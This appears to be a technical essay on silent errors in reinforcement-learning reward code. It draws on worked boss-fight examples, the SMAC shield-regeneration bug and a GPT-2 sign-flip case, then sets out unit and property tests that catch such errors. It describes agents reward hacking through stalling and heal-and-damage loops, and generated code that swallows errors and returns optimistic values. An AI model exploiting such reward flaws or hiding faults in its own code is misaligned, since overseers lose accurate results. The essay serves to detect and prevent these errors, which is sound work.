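Low success shows how much can depend on a single piece of code, though it doesn't measure silent errors either. With the full interface description, first attempts that passed every check led to average success rates between 52% and 99.5%, depending on the model and the puzzle. Under the basic prompt, generated shaping sometimes lowered success. On LavaGap, where the agent has to cross a strip of lava, the success rate was 38% with generated shaping and 64% without any shaping.

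Poor results can come from the reward function or from bad luck in training. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues trained agents on five generated functions, each with the same five random seeds, for 25 runs per task. On DoorKey-8×8, they attributed about 96% of the variation in success to which function the model had written (95% interval 66% to 100%) and none to the seed alone.

A simpler comparison on the same puzzle gave a similar result. The standard deviation of success rates was 0.3 percentage points when the researchers trained on one reward function with ten seeds, and 47.5 points when they kept one seed and changed the function. A poor result on a task like this is therefore more likely to come from the reward code than from chance, and running the training again is unlikely to help.

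The result doesn't hold for every task. On KeyCorridor, the function accounted for about 50% of the variation, with an interval from 0% to 90%. The estimates were 19% for a simulated arm reaching for a target and 7% for a hopping robot, again with wide intervals. The analysis also treats all differences between functions as one source of variation, whether they are in the weights, the subgoals rewarded or the correctness of the calculation, so even the 96% figure doesn't isolate the share caused by miscalculation.

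### Human-written code for comparison

We can't tell from studies of human-written code whether people make these mistakes less often than models. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) examined 761 programming questions and bug reports and arrived at 27 labelled faults in 11 categories. It excluded common programming errors that were not specific to deep reinforcement learning, so it would probably not have counted a developer typing the player's health instead of the boss's. It did include a category for failing to reset the environment properly between episodes, which is related to carrying an old value across a reset.

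*μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) presents a larger catalogue of faults, built from 2,787 posts and code-repository records, with a category for reward functions. Most faults in that category are poor design choices, such as a reward that is too sparse, badly weighted or undefined for some behaviour. A few concern scaling, including rewards that a developer should have rescaled.

One fault in the catalogue is a true calculation error. Some shaping rewards give every state a score, called its potential, and reward the agent for the change in potential at each step. The potential should be zero when the episode ends, but some developers had not set it to zero. The program still runs, but the agent's total reward depends partly on where the episode stopped.

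Both catalogues rely on problems that someone noticed and wrote about. For Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, Thomas and colleagues kept only questions with an accepted answer. Such records probably miss silent errors, because a developer who sees an agent learn poorly may adjust the training settings and never find the faulty line. The recorded problems were also hard to classify. The researchers labelling the posts had an agreement score of 0.546, where 1 is perfect, before they discussed their disagreements, and 0.926 afterwards.

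## What does an agent learn from a wrongly calculated reward?

Even a reliable count of errors wouldn't measure how much harm they do, because some faulty reward functions have the same best policy as the correct one. Training favours the behaviour with the highest return, so an error does most damage when it changes which behaviours score higher.

The table gives undiscounted returns for three ways of playing the boss-fight game. One player covers the whole level and wins with 40 health left, as in the earlier example. Another walks the whole level unhurt and never attacks. The third runs into the boss and dies at once, without advancing or doing any damage.

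| Reward code | Wins with 40 health left | Avoids the fight | Dies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.9 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Wrong denominator | 5.9 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Integer division | 1.9 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Inverted comparison | 2.9 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Wrong entity | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Reversed subtraction | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

With a wrong denominator, integer division or an inverted comparison, winning still earns the most reward and dying the least. But the agent may learn more slowly, because integer division removes the reward for hitting the boss, and the inverted comparison gives every player the half-health bonus on the first step. Integer division does more harm if the boss can heal, because it gives the agent a penalty of 1 for each step of healing. The agent could avoid this penalty by never hitting the boss, since a boss at full health can't heal.

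The table leaves out two of the seven errors. If the code rewards the boss's remaining health at every step, the total depends mainly on how long the episode lasts. If a value carries over from the previous episode, it changes the return by an amount that the agent can't affect in the new episode, so this error adds noise to training but doesn't change the best policy.

### Errors that keep the best policy

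If the code multiplies the entire reward by a positive constant, for example by returning every term as a percentage instead of a fraction, the best policy stays the same. Every policy's return is multiplied by the same constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Training can still become slower or less stable, because many algorithms are sensitive to the scale of the reward.

Multiplying a single term has no such guarantee. Suppose the player and the boss exchange blows and lose 20 health each. Under the correct formula, the boss and player terms add up to 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so the exchange is penalised. If the code divides the boss's loss by 100 instead of 400, the sum is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. An exchange should be rewarded only when the boss loses more than twice as much health as the player, but the faulty code rewards it whenever the boss loses more than half as much. An agent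 that can win without losing health has the same best policy under both formulas, because every win takes the same 400 health from the boss. An agent that can't win reliably will learn to accept exchanges that the correct formula penalises.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step is safe only if all episodes have the same length. A stray 0.01 per step adds 10 to the undiscounted return of a 1,000-step episode but only 1 to that of a 100-step episode, so it favours long episodes.

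Shaping rewards based on the change in a state's potential can also leave the best policy alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, wrote the potential of state s as Φ(s) and added this amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these amounts is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

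Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends on the starting state alone. Every policy that starts there gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of shaping changes the best policy in at least one environment.

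The proof holds whatever the potential measures, which gives some protection against calculation errors. If a model wrote exact potential-based shaping but read the player's health instead of the boss's, the best policy would still be the best, because the shaping gives no policy an advantage in the long run. The shaping would still point the agent in an unhelpful direction, which could delay learning.

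The boss term is close to this form, with the potential equal to minus the boss's remaining health fraction. Without discounting, F equals the fraction of health the boss lost in the step. With γ at 0.99, the exact shaping reward for the worked transition would be 0.8 − 0.99 × 0.75 = 0.0575, instead of 0.05.

A bigger difference comes at the end of the episode, where setting the potential to zero would credit a dying player with all the health the boss still had, so winners and losers would collect the same total. The designer's formula deliberately gives more reward for more damage, so errors in it can change the best policy. Within an episode, gains and losses in the boss's health still cancel, as they would with a potential, so health that the boss loses, regains and loses again counts only once.

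### Errors that reward the opposite behaviour

When the boss term uses the player's health, a player who loses a full health bar gets 1 from that term and −0.5 from the player term. The total reward is 0.5, but it should be −0.5. Each point of health lost adds 0.005 to the reward.

The effect depends on how skilled the agent is. A beginner that never wins can collect 0.5 by standing in front of the boss, while hitting the boss earns it nothing until the half-health bonus. A skilled agent still does best by winning, because covering the level, reaching the bonus and winning together earn 2.2. But its best policy is to win with as little health left as possible, because it gets almost 0.5 more if it first lets the boss take nearly all its health.

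If the subtraction is reversed, the agent gets a reward of -1 for taking the boss from full health to zero. Covering the level and winning unhurt is then worth 1.2, compared with 1.0 for avoiding the fight. Fighting gives a higher reward only if the agent wins with more than 60 health left. Since an untrained agent can't do that, it would probably learn to stay away from the boss and might never discover that winning unhurt is better.

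A sign error of this kind once affected the training of a language model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Their reward had two parts:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is a score from a second model, trained on people's comparisons of texts. The other part, weighted by β, is a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language. It grows when the model being trained gives a text a higher probability (π) than the original GPT-2 does (ρ).

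A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole expression, including its penalty for text to which the original GPT-2 assigned low probability, would normally produce gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, so the two reversals presumably cancelled for that term and left the model with a penalty for strange text and a reward for text that people disliked. The model therefore kept writing fluent English. The people rating texts had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit material, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after it had finished.

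Human programmers made this mistake, and the score came from a learned model, not from variables in a game, but it still shows how the effects of sign errors can differ. Reversing one term produced a competent model with the opposite goal, while reversing everything would probably have caused an obvious failure.

### Errors that reward stalling

Suppose the code rewards the boss's remaining health at every step, and the boss has 300 of its 400 health. If the agent stops attacking and stays alive, it collects 0.75 per step. With γ at 0.99, an endless stall is worth

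0.75 + 0.75γ + 0.75γ² + … = 0.75 / (1 − 0.99) = 75

The rewards for winning, passing half health and covering the rest of the level come to about 2. An agent that wins also collects the boss's shrinking health fraction on the way, but this adds at most 5.25, because at 20 health per blow the boss dies in 15 steps. A time limit doesn't remove the incentive to stall, since stalling earns 47.5 in the first 100 steps.

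Never attacking would be even better, with a value of 100. A blow that takes 20 health from the boss lowers the reward by 0.05 on every later step, for a total loss of about 5. Under the correct formula, the same blow earns 0.05. The agent has to survive to collect the reward, so it would probably learn to dodge, block or keep its distance.

The expression that Lu and colleagues found in their model's boss-fight code has a different effect, because it measures the total health lost so far. If the code added that fraction to the reward at every step, each blow would raise all later rewards, and the agent would learn to attack. But once the boss was down to 20 health, stalling would be worth 0.95 / 0.01 = 95, while the last blow would end the episode, so the agent would learn to stall rather than win.

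### Errors that reward repetition

Now suppose the boss can heal. It regains 20 of its 400 health, and the player then removes those 20. The boss's health is back where it started, so the rewards for the two steps should add up to zero.

| What the code does with a negative change | Boss regains 20 | Boss loses 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the sign | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Cuts it to zero | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
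| Takes the absolute value | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

If the boss heals on every second step, an endless loop of healing and damage is worth about 2.5 when the code sets negative changes to zero and 5 when it takes absolute values, while winning is worth 1. If a full cycle takes 20 steps, the loop is worth less than 0.3 in the version that sets negative changes to zero, so winning is the better choice there. If the boss never heals, all three versions give the same reward.

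Ng and colleagues describe an earlier case like the one in the second row. Researchers training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle rewarded it for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

Similar loops can arise when the code computes exactly what its designers intended. *AI Finds A Way* describes an agent trained on the score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, scoring about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race. The same reward would have been much safer if the targets had stayed down, so a reviewer has to know the game's rules as well as the code.

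### The StarCraft shield case

The best-documented error of this kind is in human-written code. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a set of small battles in StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each allied unit, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. The aim is to win as many battles as possible. The default reward combines a bonus for winning with shaping rewards for damaging and killing enemies. Units of the Protoss race have shields, which an attacker must remove before it can reduce their health. These shields regenerate if the unit takes no new damage.

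In a first-hand account in *AI Finds A Way*, Samvelyan writes that when the agents had a chance to kill Protoss units, they repeatedly let the units recover their shields and then damaged them again. This raised the agents' reward but was a poor way to fight.

A reward that ignored healing would be enough to explain this behaviour, but the code went further. Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *UneVEn*, describe the default calculation as

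reward = |delta_enemy + delta_deaths|

The first quantity, `delta_enemy`, is the enemies' combined health and shields before the step minus the same total afterwards. The second is a bonus for each kill. When shields regenerate, `delta_enemy` can be negative, and the code takes the absolute value to keep the reward positive. If enemies regain 20 shield points while nobody attacks, the reward is 20 before scaling. Attacking can lower the reward. If the agents do 15 damage during a step in which other enemies regain 20, the reward falls to |15 − 20| = 5.

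Samvelyan and colleagues describe a reward for damage, but the code also rewarded recovery, so the case involves a silent calculation error as well as a badly chosen objective. Samvelyan's account doesn't mention the absolute value, so it is unclear how much each fault contributed to the agents' behavior.

The extra reward could be large. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) gives the bonuses as 10 for a kill and 200 for a win, and explains that the code scales the total so that a complete victory should be worth 20. In the battle of three Stalkers against five Zealots, each Zealot has 100 health and 50 shield points, so the unscaled total is 5 × 150 + 5 × 10 + 200 = 1,000. Each point is therefore worth 0.02 after scaling, and the bonus for winning is worth 4. If one Zealot regains its whole shield and loses it again, the absolute value makes both changes positive, which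 adds 100 points, or 2 after scaling. Two such cycles match the bonus for winning. The paper notes that returns can exceed 20 because of regeneration.

It is unclear how often agents could use this loop. *JaxMARL* (2023) leaves shields out of its simplified version of SMAC because they recharge only after 10 seconds out of combat and so are unlikely to recharge within one skirmish. At *SMAClite*'s timing of half a second per step, the agents would have to leave a unit alone for about 20 steps. That is slow but possible, because Stalkers shoot from a distance and can make Zealots chase them while staying out of reach. A Zealot that nobody shoots during the chase could have time to recover its shields.

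Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the absolute value mattered. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, using the original reward and versions that kept the sign. One of those versions gave no penalty for allied losses, so it differed from the original only in dropping the absolute value. The choice of reward made little difference on most maps, but the signed versions did better on some. The researchers hypothesized that the original reward could hold back learning by rewarding agents when enemies healed. Only six of the 14 battles that Samvelyan and colleagues list have Protoss enemies, so many maps would have given agents little opportunity to exploit the error.

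It is unclear whether the code still contains this error. *AI Finds A Way* mentions in passing that the exploit was later patched, but Gupta and colleagues still described the absolute value as part of the default reward in 2021, two years after SMAC appeared. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / oxwhirl/smac issues and pull requests*, an index of activity in the project's code repository, lists issue 72, "Bug in Reward function", and pull request 76, a proposed code change titled "Prevent positive reward for allowing enemies to heal". Both were still open more than three years after submission, so the maintainers had not adopted that fix by then, though they may have changed the reward in some other way.

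### When training tolerates errors

Research on language models suggests that training can succeed despite many wrong rewards. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks. A second model, the verifier, checked each answer against a list of weighted criteria, and its verdicts determined the reward. The study compared verifiers of different quality, using three stronger models as references. Models trained with an inexpensive verifier, Gemma 4 26B, came within about one percentage point of the best result on average, and grading cost roughly 1% of what it did with the reference models.

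Three of the same researchers had earlier tested random errors in a more controlled way, by training models to write code and randomly reversing some of the pass or fail results. According to Plesner and colleagues' summary of that work, performance stayed within about one point of error-free training when up to 20% of the results were wrong.

The rule about positive constants helps to explain why. Suppose the correct reward r is 0 or 1, and a random error reverses it with probability p. The average reward the model receives is

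(1 − p)r + p(1 − r) = p + (1 − 2p)r

With p at 0.2, the expected reward is 0.2 + 0.6r, a positive multiple of the correct reward plus a constant. The constant does no harm because each answer receives exactly one reward. With enough training examples, the remaining randomness averages out. If p rises above 0.5, the multiplier becomes negative, and training pushes the model towards wrong answers.

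Most errors in reward code are systematic. The code makes the same mistake each time the same situation occurs, so averaging over more episodes does not remove the error. The agent can also learn to cause that situation. Suppose enemies heal on one step in a hundred during early training. A reward function that takes the absolute value of the change in enemy health would give the correct reward on the other 99 steps, so it would seem accurate at first. But if healing enemies increases the agent's total reward, the agent will make it happen more often, and the share of wrong rewards will rise.

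Verifiers make systematic errors too, and results from Plesner and colleagues suggest that the harm depends on more than the overall error rate. They measured each verifier's agreement with the reference models by F1, a score that counts both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected criteria and equals 1 for perfect agreement. On the hard medical tasks, the verifiers Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both scored about 0.76. Yet training with Gemma gave the 8-billion-parameter model one of the best results, while training with Qwen3 8B left it worse than before training. Qwen3 8B was a verifier of the model's own type and may have shared its blind spots. Training with a weaker verifier, with an F1 of 0.54, still improved the 8-billion-parameter model on these tasks but made the smallest model much worse.

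The study doesn't identify which errors caused the damage, and it didn't specifically test whether models learned to exploit a verifier's biases. Its tasks also give less room for exploitation than a game does, because each answer receives one score of at most 1, while a game agent can collect a wrongly calculated reward on every step.

The tolerance results therefore apply best to errors that the agent can't influence. Among the seven errors, they best fit a value carried across a reset, which varies with the previous episode and adds noise to the first step of the next. They fit the absolute value in the StarCraft code poorly, because agents could increase the error by choosing when to stop shooting.

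## Why do these errors go unnoticed?

The absolute-value error in the StarCraft reward code was still there two years after the code appeared. Errors like this can last because the usual signs of a bug are missing or have another explanation.

### The code returns a valid number

Python raises no error when the boss term subtracts one player health value from another. A type checker, which compares the declared types of values before the program runs, would also accept the line because every health value is an integer. If the developer declared boss health and player health as separate types, the checker could reject a player value passed to a function that expects a boss value, but it would still accept two boss values in the wrong order.

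Generated code can also hide an error that Python would have reported. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, describes a pattern that engineers notice in such code: it catches errors without reporting them, returns optimistic values and carries on. The paper argues that ordinary code review is poorly suited to finding this, because human programmers do it less often. In reward code, the pattern could look like this invented example:

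```python
try:
    boss_lost = (before.boss_hp - after.boss_hp) / after.boss_max
except Exception:
    boss_lost = 0.0
```

If the variable is named `boss_health` in the game, the calculation fails at every step and the boss term is always 0. The worked transition then returns −0.015, the same as with integer division. Without the `try` block, the program would stop on the first step.

### Most steps look correct

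The wrong-entity error doesn't show in the worked transition because both characters lose the same fraction of their health. In real play, the two values usually match because neither character is losing health. Suppose a winning fight lasts 600 steps, the player hits the boss on 20 of them, and the boss hits the player on 12 others. The faulty boss term is wrong on those 32 steps and returns the correct value, 0, on the other 568. A reviewer who checks ten steps at random has about a 58% chance of seeing only correct values.

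Wang and colleagues print a reward function that their model wrote for the key-and-door puzzle, and it appears to contain a real error of this kind. The function subtracts 0.02 at every step once 80% of the time limit has passed, unless a `goal_reached` flag is true, but no line sets the flag to true. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the mistake affects only the last step of a late success, where the agent wrongly loses 0.02. The researchers point out two other problems in the function but not this one.

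Tests can miss an error when the code gives the right answer for the inputs they use. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) gives the example of a faulty function that should find the next palindrome, a number that reads the same in both directions. The function is right for 120 and wrong for 123. A useful test needs both an input that exposes the error and the correct expected answer. The paper reports that models without special training often do better on one of these at the expense of the other.

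### Training looks successful

An agent learns to increase whatever the code returns, so a rising reward curve isn't evidence that the code is correct. Suppose an agent training on the wrong-entity code first learns to walk the whole level unhurt, earning a return of 1.0. It then learns to finish the level and let the boss kill it, earning a return of 1.5. Under the correct formula, its return would have fallen from 1.0 to 0.5.

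The designer sees only that the return has risen. A return of 1.5 looks reasonable because an agent could earn it under the correct formula by covering the level, reducing the boss's health to 160 and losing 60 of its own (1 + 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.3).

Sometimes the agent still learns the task because other reward terms make up for the broken one. With integer division, for example, winning still earns more than avoiding the fight, so an agent that discovers how to win will keep winning. The only symptom may be slower learning, which the designer can't recognise without a correct version for comparison.

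The model-written code for the key-and-door puzzle may contain a dead term of this kind. After several revisions, the function recorded how far the agent had moved along one axis before and after opening the door, but never used either value to calculate the reward. Wang and colleagues list this tracking as an improvement meant to guide exploration. The trained agent solved the puzzle in 99% of episodes, presumably because of the bonuses for picking up the key and opening the door. A comment in the code includes "no continuous reward", so the model may have left out a bonus on purpose. Either way, with such a high success rate, nobody had a reason to check whether the tracking had any effect.

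### Poor results have other explanations

When an agent performs badly, the reward code is only one of several possible causes. Booth and colleagues showed how much training settings can matter in a grid world where an agent must eat but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how long the trained agents avoided hunger, then repeated the ranking with different settings. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between rankings at two different learning rates was 0.11.

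One reward function had an average score of about 5,000 to 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 87,000 to 102,000 with 0.8. A developer with a faulty reward function could therefore change the discount factor, see a large improvement and conclude that the code was fine.

The other explanations are sometimes right. For a simulated hopping robot, Wang and colleagues tried two ways of revising the reward, which gave average returns of 525 and 472, while training without shaping for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 raised the average from 453 to 882. Bad luck with the random seed is another possible cause, although it explained almost nothing on the key-and-door puzzle.

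Designers may also blame poor results on the weights of the reward terms, since they expect to adjust those weights. Language models can make the same mistake. In one case, a model given feedback on poor results changed the weights in a reward function but left a reversed sign in place.

### Measurements can be wrong too

A separate success metric should reveal when an agent earns reward without doing the task, but it can miss this if it shares code with the reward. Suppose the reward, the training log and the success metric all call a function named `boss_health()`, which returns the player's health by mistake. The log plots the player's lost health as "boss damage", and the metric counts a win whenever the player dies. An agent that runs straight into the boss then has a success rate of 100%. Booth and colleagues note that researchers often use the reward function itself to measure success,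 in which case the two cannot disagree.

Wang and colleagues corrected a success metric in their own study. The current version, from October 2026, reports success rates for the lava puzzle, LavaGap, "under corrected task-success accounting". Hand-written shaping reached 63% and revised model-written shaping 54%, and neither did better than training without shaping. The wording implies that an earlier count was wrong. But the paper doesn't say how much the correction changed the results or what the fault was, so it is unclear whether the code had misread a variable.

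The same study describes a different measurement fault. The researchers judged each reward function by a probe run, a short training run before the full one. If the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%, the system warned the model that the agent was exploiting the reward. But success was not defined for the running and hopping robots, so their `is_success` field was always false. As a result, the warning appeared in every round, and the model kept removing useful shaping terms.

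The researchers replaced this check with one based on whether the return was rising or falling, which stopped the false warnings. Performance did not clearly improve. The average return rose from 2,040 to 2,215 for the running robot and fell slightly for the hopping one, but both changes were within the normal variation between runs.

An apparently silent error in evaluation code can also turn out to be a crash. Agents4Science's *Detailed Code Audit Report* examines a submission to a conference for papers whose main authors are AI systems, which used reinforcement learning to plan investments in office buildings. According to the audit, the code that chose actions during evaluation used only the last layer of the agent's neural network, so it would produce wrong results. But by the audit's own figures, that layer takes 64 inputs and the state has only 14 values, so applying the layer to the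 state would stop the program with an error.

The result files were missing, and according to a note with the code, training had not run because a required library was unavailable. The audit shows that a language model extracted parameters and wrote explanations, but not that one wrote the faulty line. The case is therefore not evidence of a silent error in model-written code.

### Tests can repeat the misunderstanding

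A model that writes both the reward code and its tests can make the same mistake in both. After writing the wrong-entity line, for example, it might add this test:

```python
before = State(boss_hp=320, player_hp=80)
after = State(boss_hp=320, player_hp=75)
assert boss_term(before, after) == 0.05
```

The boss has lost no health, so the correct answer is 0. This invented test passes on the faulty code and would fail on the correct code.

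Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models on general Python programming tasks. They collected model-written solutions that ran without crashing but returned wrong answers, and left out those that failed more than half of the reference tests. They counted a fault as detected if a model's test failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one. Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation.

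Giving the models the description as well as the code raised fault detection by an average of only 1.9 percentage points over the code alone. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not raise detection to the level reached with the description alone. With self-checking, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests but detected fewer faults than it did with the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone.

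The tests usually ran about 95% or more of the lines in each solution, so measuring code coverage would not have revealed the problem. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect the expected answers were at fault. Tests written from the description alone often used fewer inputs that triggered a fault, yet detected more faults overall. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, also identifies expected answers that match faulty code as a central problem.

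Writing tests in a separate conversation keeps the model from seeing the faulty code, but it can still misread the request in the same way. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave four models 50 bugs from open-source Python projects and had each model try to fix every bug five times. On 19 bugs, GPT-5 submitted a fix every time and none passed the project's tests. Its wrong fixes for the same bug were much more alike than fixes for different bugs, which suggests a repeated misreading rather than random slips.

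Using a different model may not help either, since for seven of the bugs, at least three of the four models produced wrong fixes in all five attempts. When Mehta told GPT-5 to write a failing test before editing the code, its overall success rate stayed at 44%, although the number of bugs with five wrong fixes fell from 19 to 16. These models are no longer the strongest available, and neither study tested reward code, so the rates for current models writing reward code could be quite different.

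### Small edits hide the context

When a model edits an existing reward file, the reviewer usually sees a diff, which lists the changed lines and a few lines around them. In this invented example, the model has added a reward for damaging the boss:

```diff
 reward += new_ground
+reward += 1.0 * boss_delta / boss_max
```

The new line looks reasonable, but whether it is correct depends on a definition in another file:

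```python
# combat.py
boss_delta = after.boss_hp - before.boss_hp
```

The value is negative when the boss loses health, so the edit penalises every hit. On the worked transition, it adds −0.05 instead of 0.05. The diff doesn't show `combat.py` because that file hasn't changed. If neither the model nor the reviewer opens it, both have to guess the sign from the name. Names are unreliable when conventions differ within a project, as they did in the template that Lu and colleagues gave their model.

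Code can pass a project's existing tests and still be wrong, because those tests may not cover the new behaviour. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced human-written changes to open-source projects with model-written ones and ran each project's tests. GPT-4o's changes passed in 124 cases, Ministral3's in 84 and Qwen3-Coder's in 77. The researchers also examined all 212 changes by hand and found incorrect code that had passed, including changes that failed to fix the bug or add the feature.

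A repair request can also lead a model to change code that was already correct. In another experiment, Mehta fixed the bugs first but still gave the models the original bug reports. The right response was to change nothing, yet every model edited the code in 60% to 90% of its runs. A complaint that an agent isn't learning to attack could have the same effect. Even if the agent only needs more training, the model may reverse a correct subtraction, and the reviewer would see a one-line change that seems to address the complaint.

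## Which tests catch the error before training?

A reversed subtraction can look reasonable in a diff, but it will fail a test that contains the right answer. The tester has to work out that answer by hand from the game's rules and the designer's formula. If the expected value is copied from the code's output, the test will pass even if the code is wrong. A model that writes both the code and the tests can also repeat the same misreading in both.

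### Unit tests with hand-worked answers

A unit test calls a function on fixed inputs and compares the result with an expected value. The worked transition makes a simple one:

```python
def test_worked_transition():
    before = State(boss_hp=320, player_hp=80, furthest=1200)
    after = State(boss_hp=300, player_hp=75, furthest=1240)
    total, terms = reward(before, after, {"half_paid": False})
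    assert total == approx(0.035)
```

`State` fills in anything the test leaves out: full health, maximum health of 400 for the boss and 100 for the player, a level length of 4,000 and no win. `approx` allows for tiny rounding errors.

The test fails on five of the seven errors: a level in place of a change, reversed subtraction, a wrong denominator, integer division and an inverted comparison. It passes on the wrong entity, because both characters lose 5% of their health. It also passes on a value carried across a reset, because the transition comes from the middle of an episode. (Code that saves the boss's health between steps needs 320 in `memory` before the test starts, as it would have during play.)

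In a better test transition, every likely mistake produces a different number. For example, the boss's health might fall from 320 to 276 and the player's from 90 to 83.

| What the code computes | Boss term |
|---|---|
| Correct formula | 44 / 400 = 0.11 |
| Wrong entity | 7 / 100 = 0.07 |
| Player's loss over the boss's maximum | 7 / 400 = 0.0175 |
| Level in place of a change | 276 / 400 = 0.69 |
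| Health lost before this step | 1 − 320 / 400 = 0.2 |
| Reversed subtraction | −0.11 |
| Wrong denominator | 44 / 100 = 0.44 |
| Integer division | 0 |

A failed test now points to the cause, whereas on the original transition a wrong denominator and the expression from Lu and colleagues' boss fight both gave 0.2. The test should compare each term with its expected value, as well as the total. Checking the half-health term then reveals the inverted comparison, leaving only the reset error undetected.

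The test should give the two characters different maximum health, even if their maximums are equal in the game. If both maximums are 100, dividing by the wrong one has no effect until a later update raises the boss's maximum.

A comparison needs tests at its boundary and on either side of it. The half-health bonus is due when the boss falls below 200 health, so it should be 0 at 201 and 200, and 0.2 at 199. If the code has `<=` instead of `<`, only the test at 200 fails. If it has `>`, the tests at 201 and 199 fail, but the one at 200 passes. A second call at 199 with the same `memory` should return no half-health bonus. A step on which `won` changes from false to true should add 1.

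The reset error needs a test that covers two episodes:

```python
def test_first_step_after_reset():
    scorer = Scorer()
    scorer.start_episode()
    scorer.step(State(boss_hp=320), State(boss_hp=300))
    scorer.start_episode()
    total, _ = scorer.step(State(boss_hp=400), State(boss_hp=400))
    assert total == approx(0)
```

`Scorer` stands for the part of the training program that calls the reward function and clears its memory. If the old boss health is still in memory, the last step returns −0.25. A test that creates a new `memory` dictionary for each episode would miss the error, because the test would do the clearing that the training program omits.

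### Property tests

A property test checks a rule on many generated inputs. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) divides such a test into a generator, which draws the inputs, and an oracle, which decides whether each result is acceptable. The Python library Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default. When one fails, Hypothesis looks for a smaller input that also fails, so the developer gets a simple counterexample.

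Here are five properties of the boss-fight reward. The helpers `total` and `boss_term` call the reward function with fresh memory and return the total reward and the boss term, respectively.

```python
boss = st.integers(0, 400)
player = st.integers(0, 100)

@given(boss, boss, player, player)
def test_player_health_leaves_boss_term_alone(b0, b1, p0, p1):
    hurt = boss_term(State(boss_hp=b0, player_hp=p0),
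                     State(boss_hp=b1, player_hp=p1))
    unhurt = boss_term(State(boss_hp=b0), State(boss_hp=b1))
    assert hurt == approx(unhurt)

@given(boss, boss, boss)
def test_more_boss_damage_never_lowers_reward(start, x, y):
    before = State(boss_hp=start)
    more = total(before, State(boss_hp=min(x, y)))
    less = total(before, State(boss_hp=max(x, y)))
    assert more >= less - 1e-9

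@given(boss, boss, st.integers(2, 10))
def test_scaling_boss_values_changes_nothing(b0, b1, k):
    plain = total(State(boss_hp=b0), State(boss_hp=b1))
    scaled = total(State(boss_hp=k * b0, boss_max=k * 400),
                   State(boss_hp=k * b1, boss_max=k * 400))
    assert scaled == approx(plain)

@given(boss, player)
def test_no_change_gives_zero(b, p):
    s = State(boss_hp=b, player_hp=p)
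    assert total(s, s, half_paid=b < 200) == approx(0)

@given(boss, boss)
def test_damage_then_healing_sums_to_zero(b0, b1):
    first, second = State(boss_hp=b0), State(boss_hp=b1)
    there = boss_term(first, second)
    back = boss_term(second, first)
    assert there + back == approx(0)
```

All of these tests except the no-change test compare the results of two calls whose inputs differ in a known way. Naziri and colleagues call this a metamorphic oracle. With it, the developer does not have to work out an expected number for each input.

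| Error | Player health only | More boss damage | Boss values scaled | No change | Damage, then healing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | caught | | | | |
| Level in place of a change | | caught | | caught | caught |
| Reversed subtraction | | caught | | | |
| Wrong denominator | | | caught | | |
| Integer division | | | | | caught |
| Inverted comparison | | caught | | caught | |
| Value carried across a reset | | | | only if run across a reset | |

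Five of the errors have only one property that catches them, so leaving out any of the five tests lets an error through.

The scaling test must multiply only the boss's values, because if it also multiplied the player's, the factor would cancel out and code with the wrong denominator would pass. The healing test catches integer division only because Python rounds the negative result down to −1. In C#, which rounds toward zero, both results are 0 and the faulty code passes.

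The generator also has to include healing, because an error like the absolute value in the StarCraft reward shows up only when health rises.

The generator must also leave out states that can't occur. In the no-change test, `half_paid=b < 200` records that a boss already below half health has triggered the bonus. Without that setting, the correct function would give the bonus on a step where nothing happened, and the test would raise a false alarm.

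Random inputs can miss a rare case. The damage test catches the inverted comparison only when the two health values are on either side of 200 and less than 80 apart. If Hypothesis drew values evenly, about 4% of pairs would qualify, so 100 draws would have about a 98% chance of including at least one. The no-change test is more reliable because it fails whenever the boss has more than 200 health.

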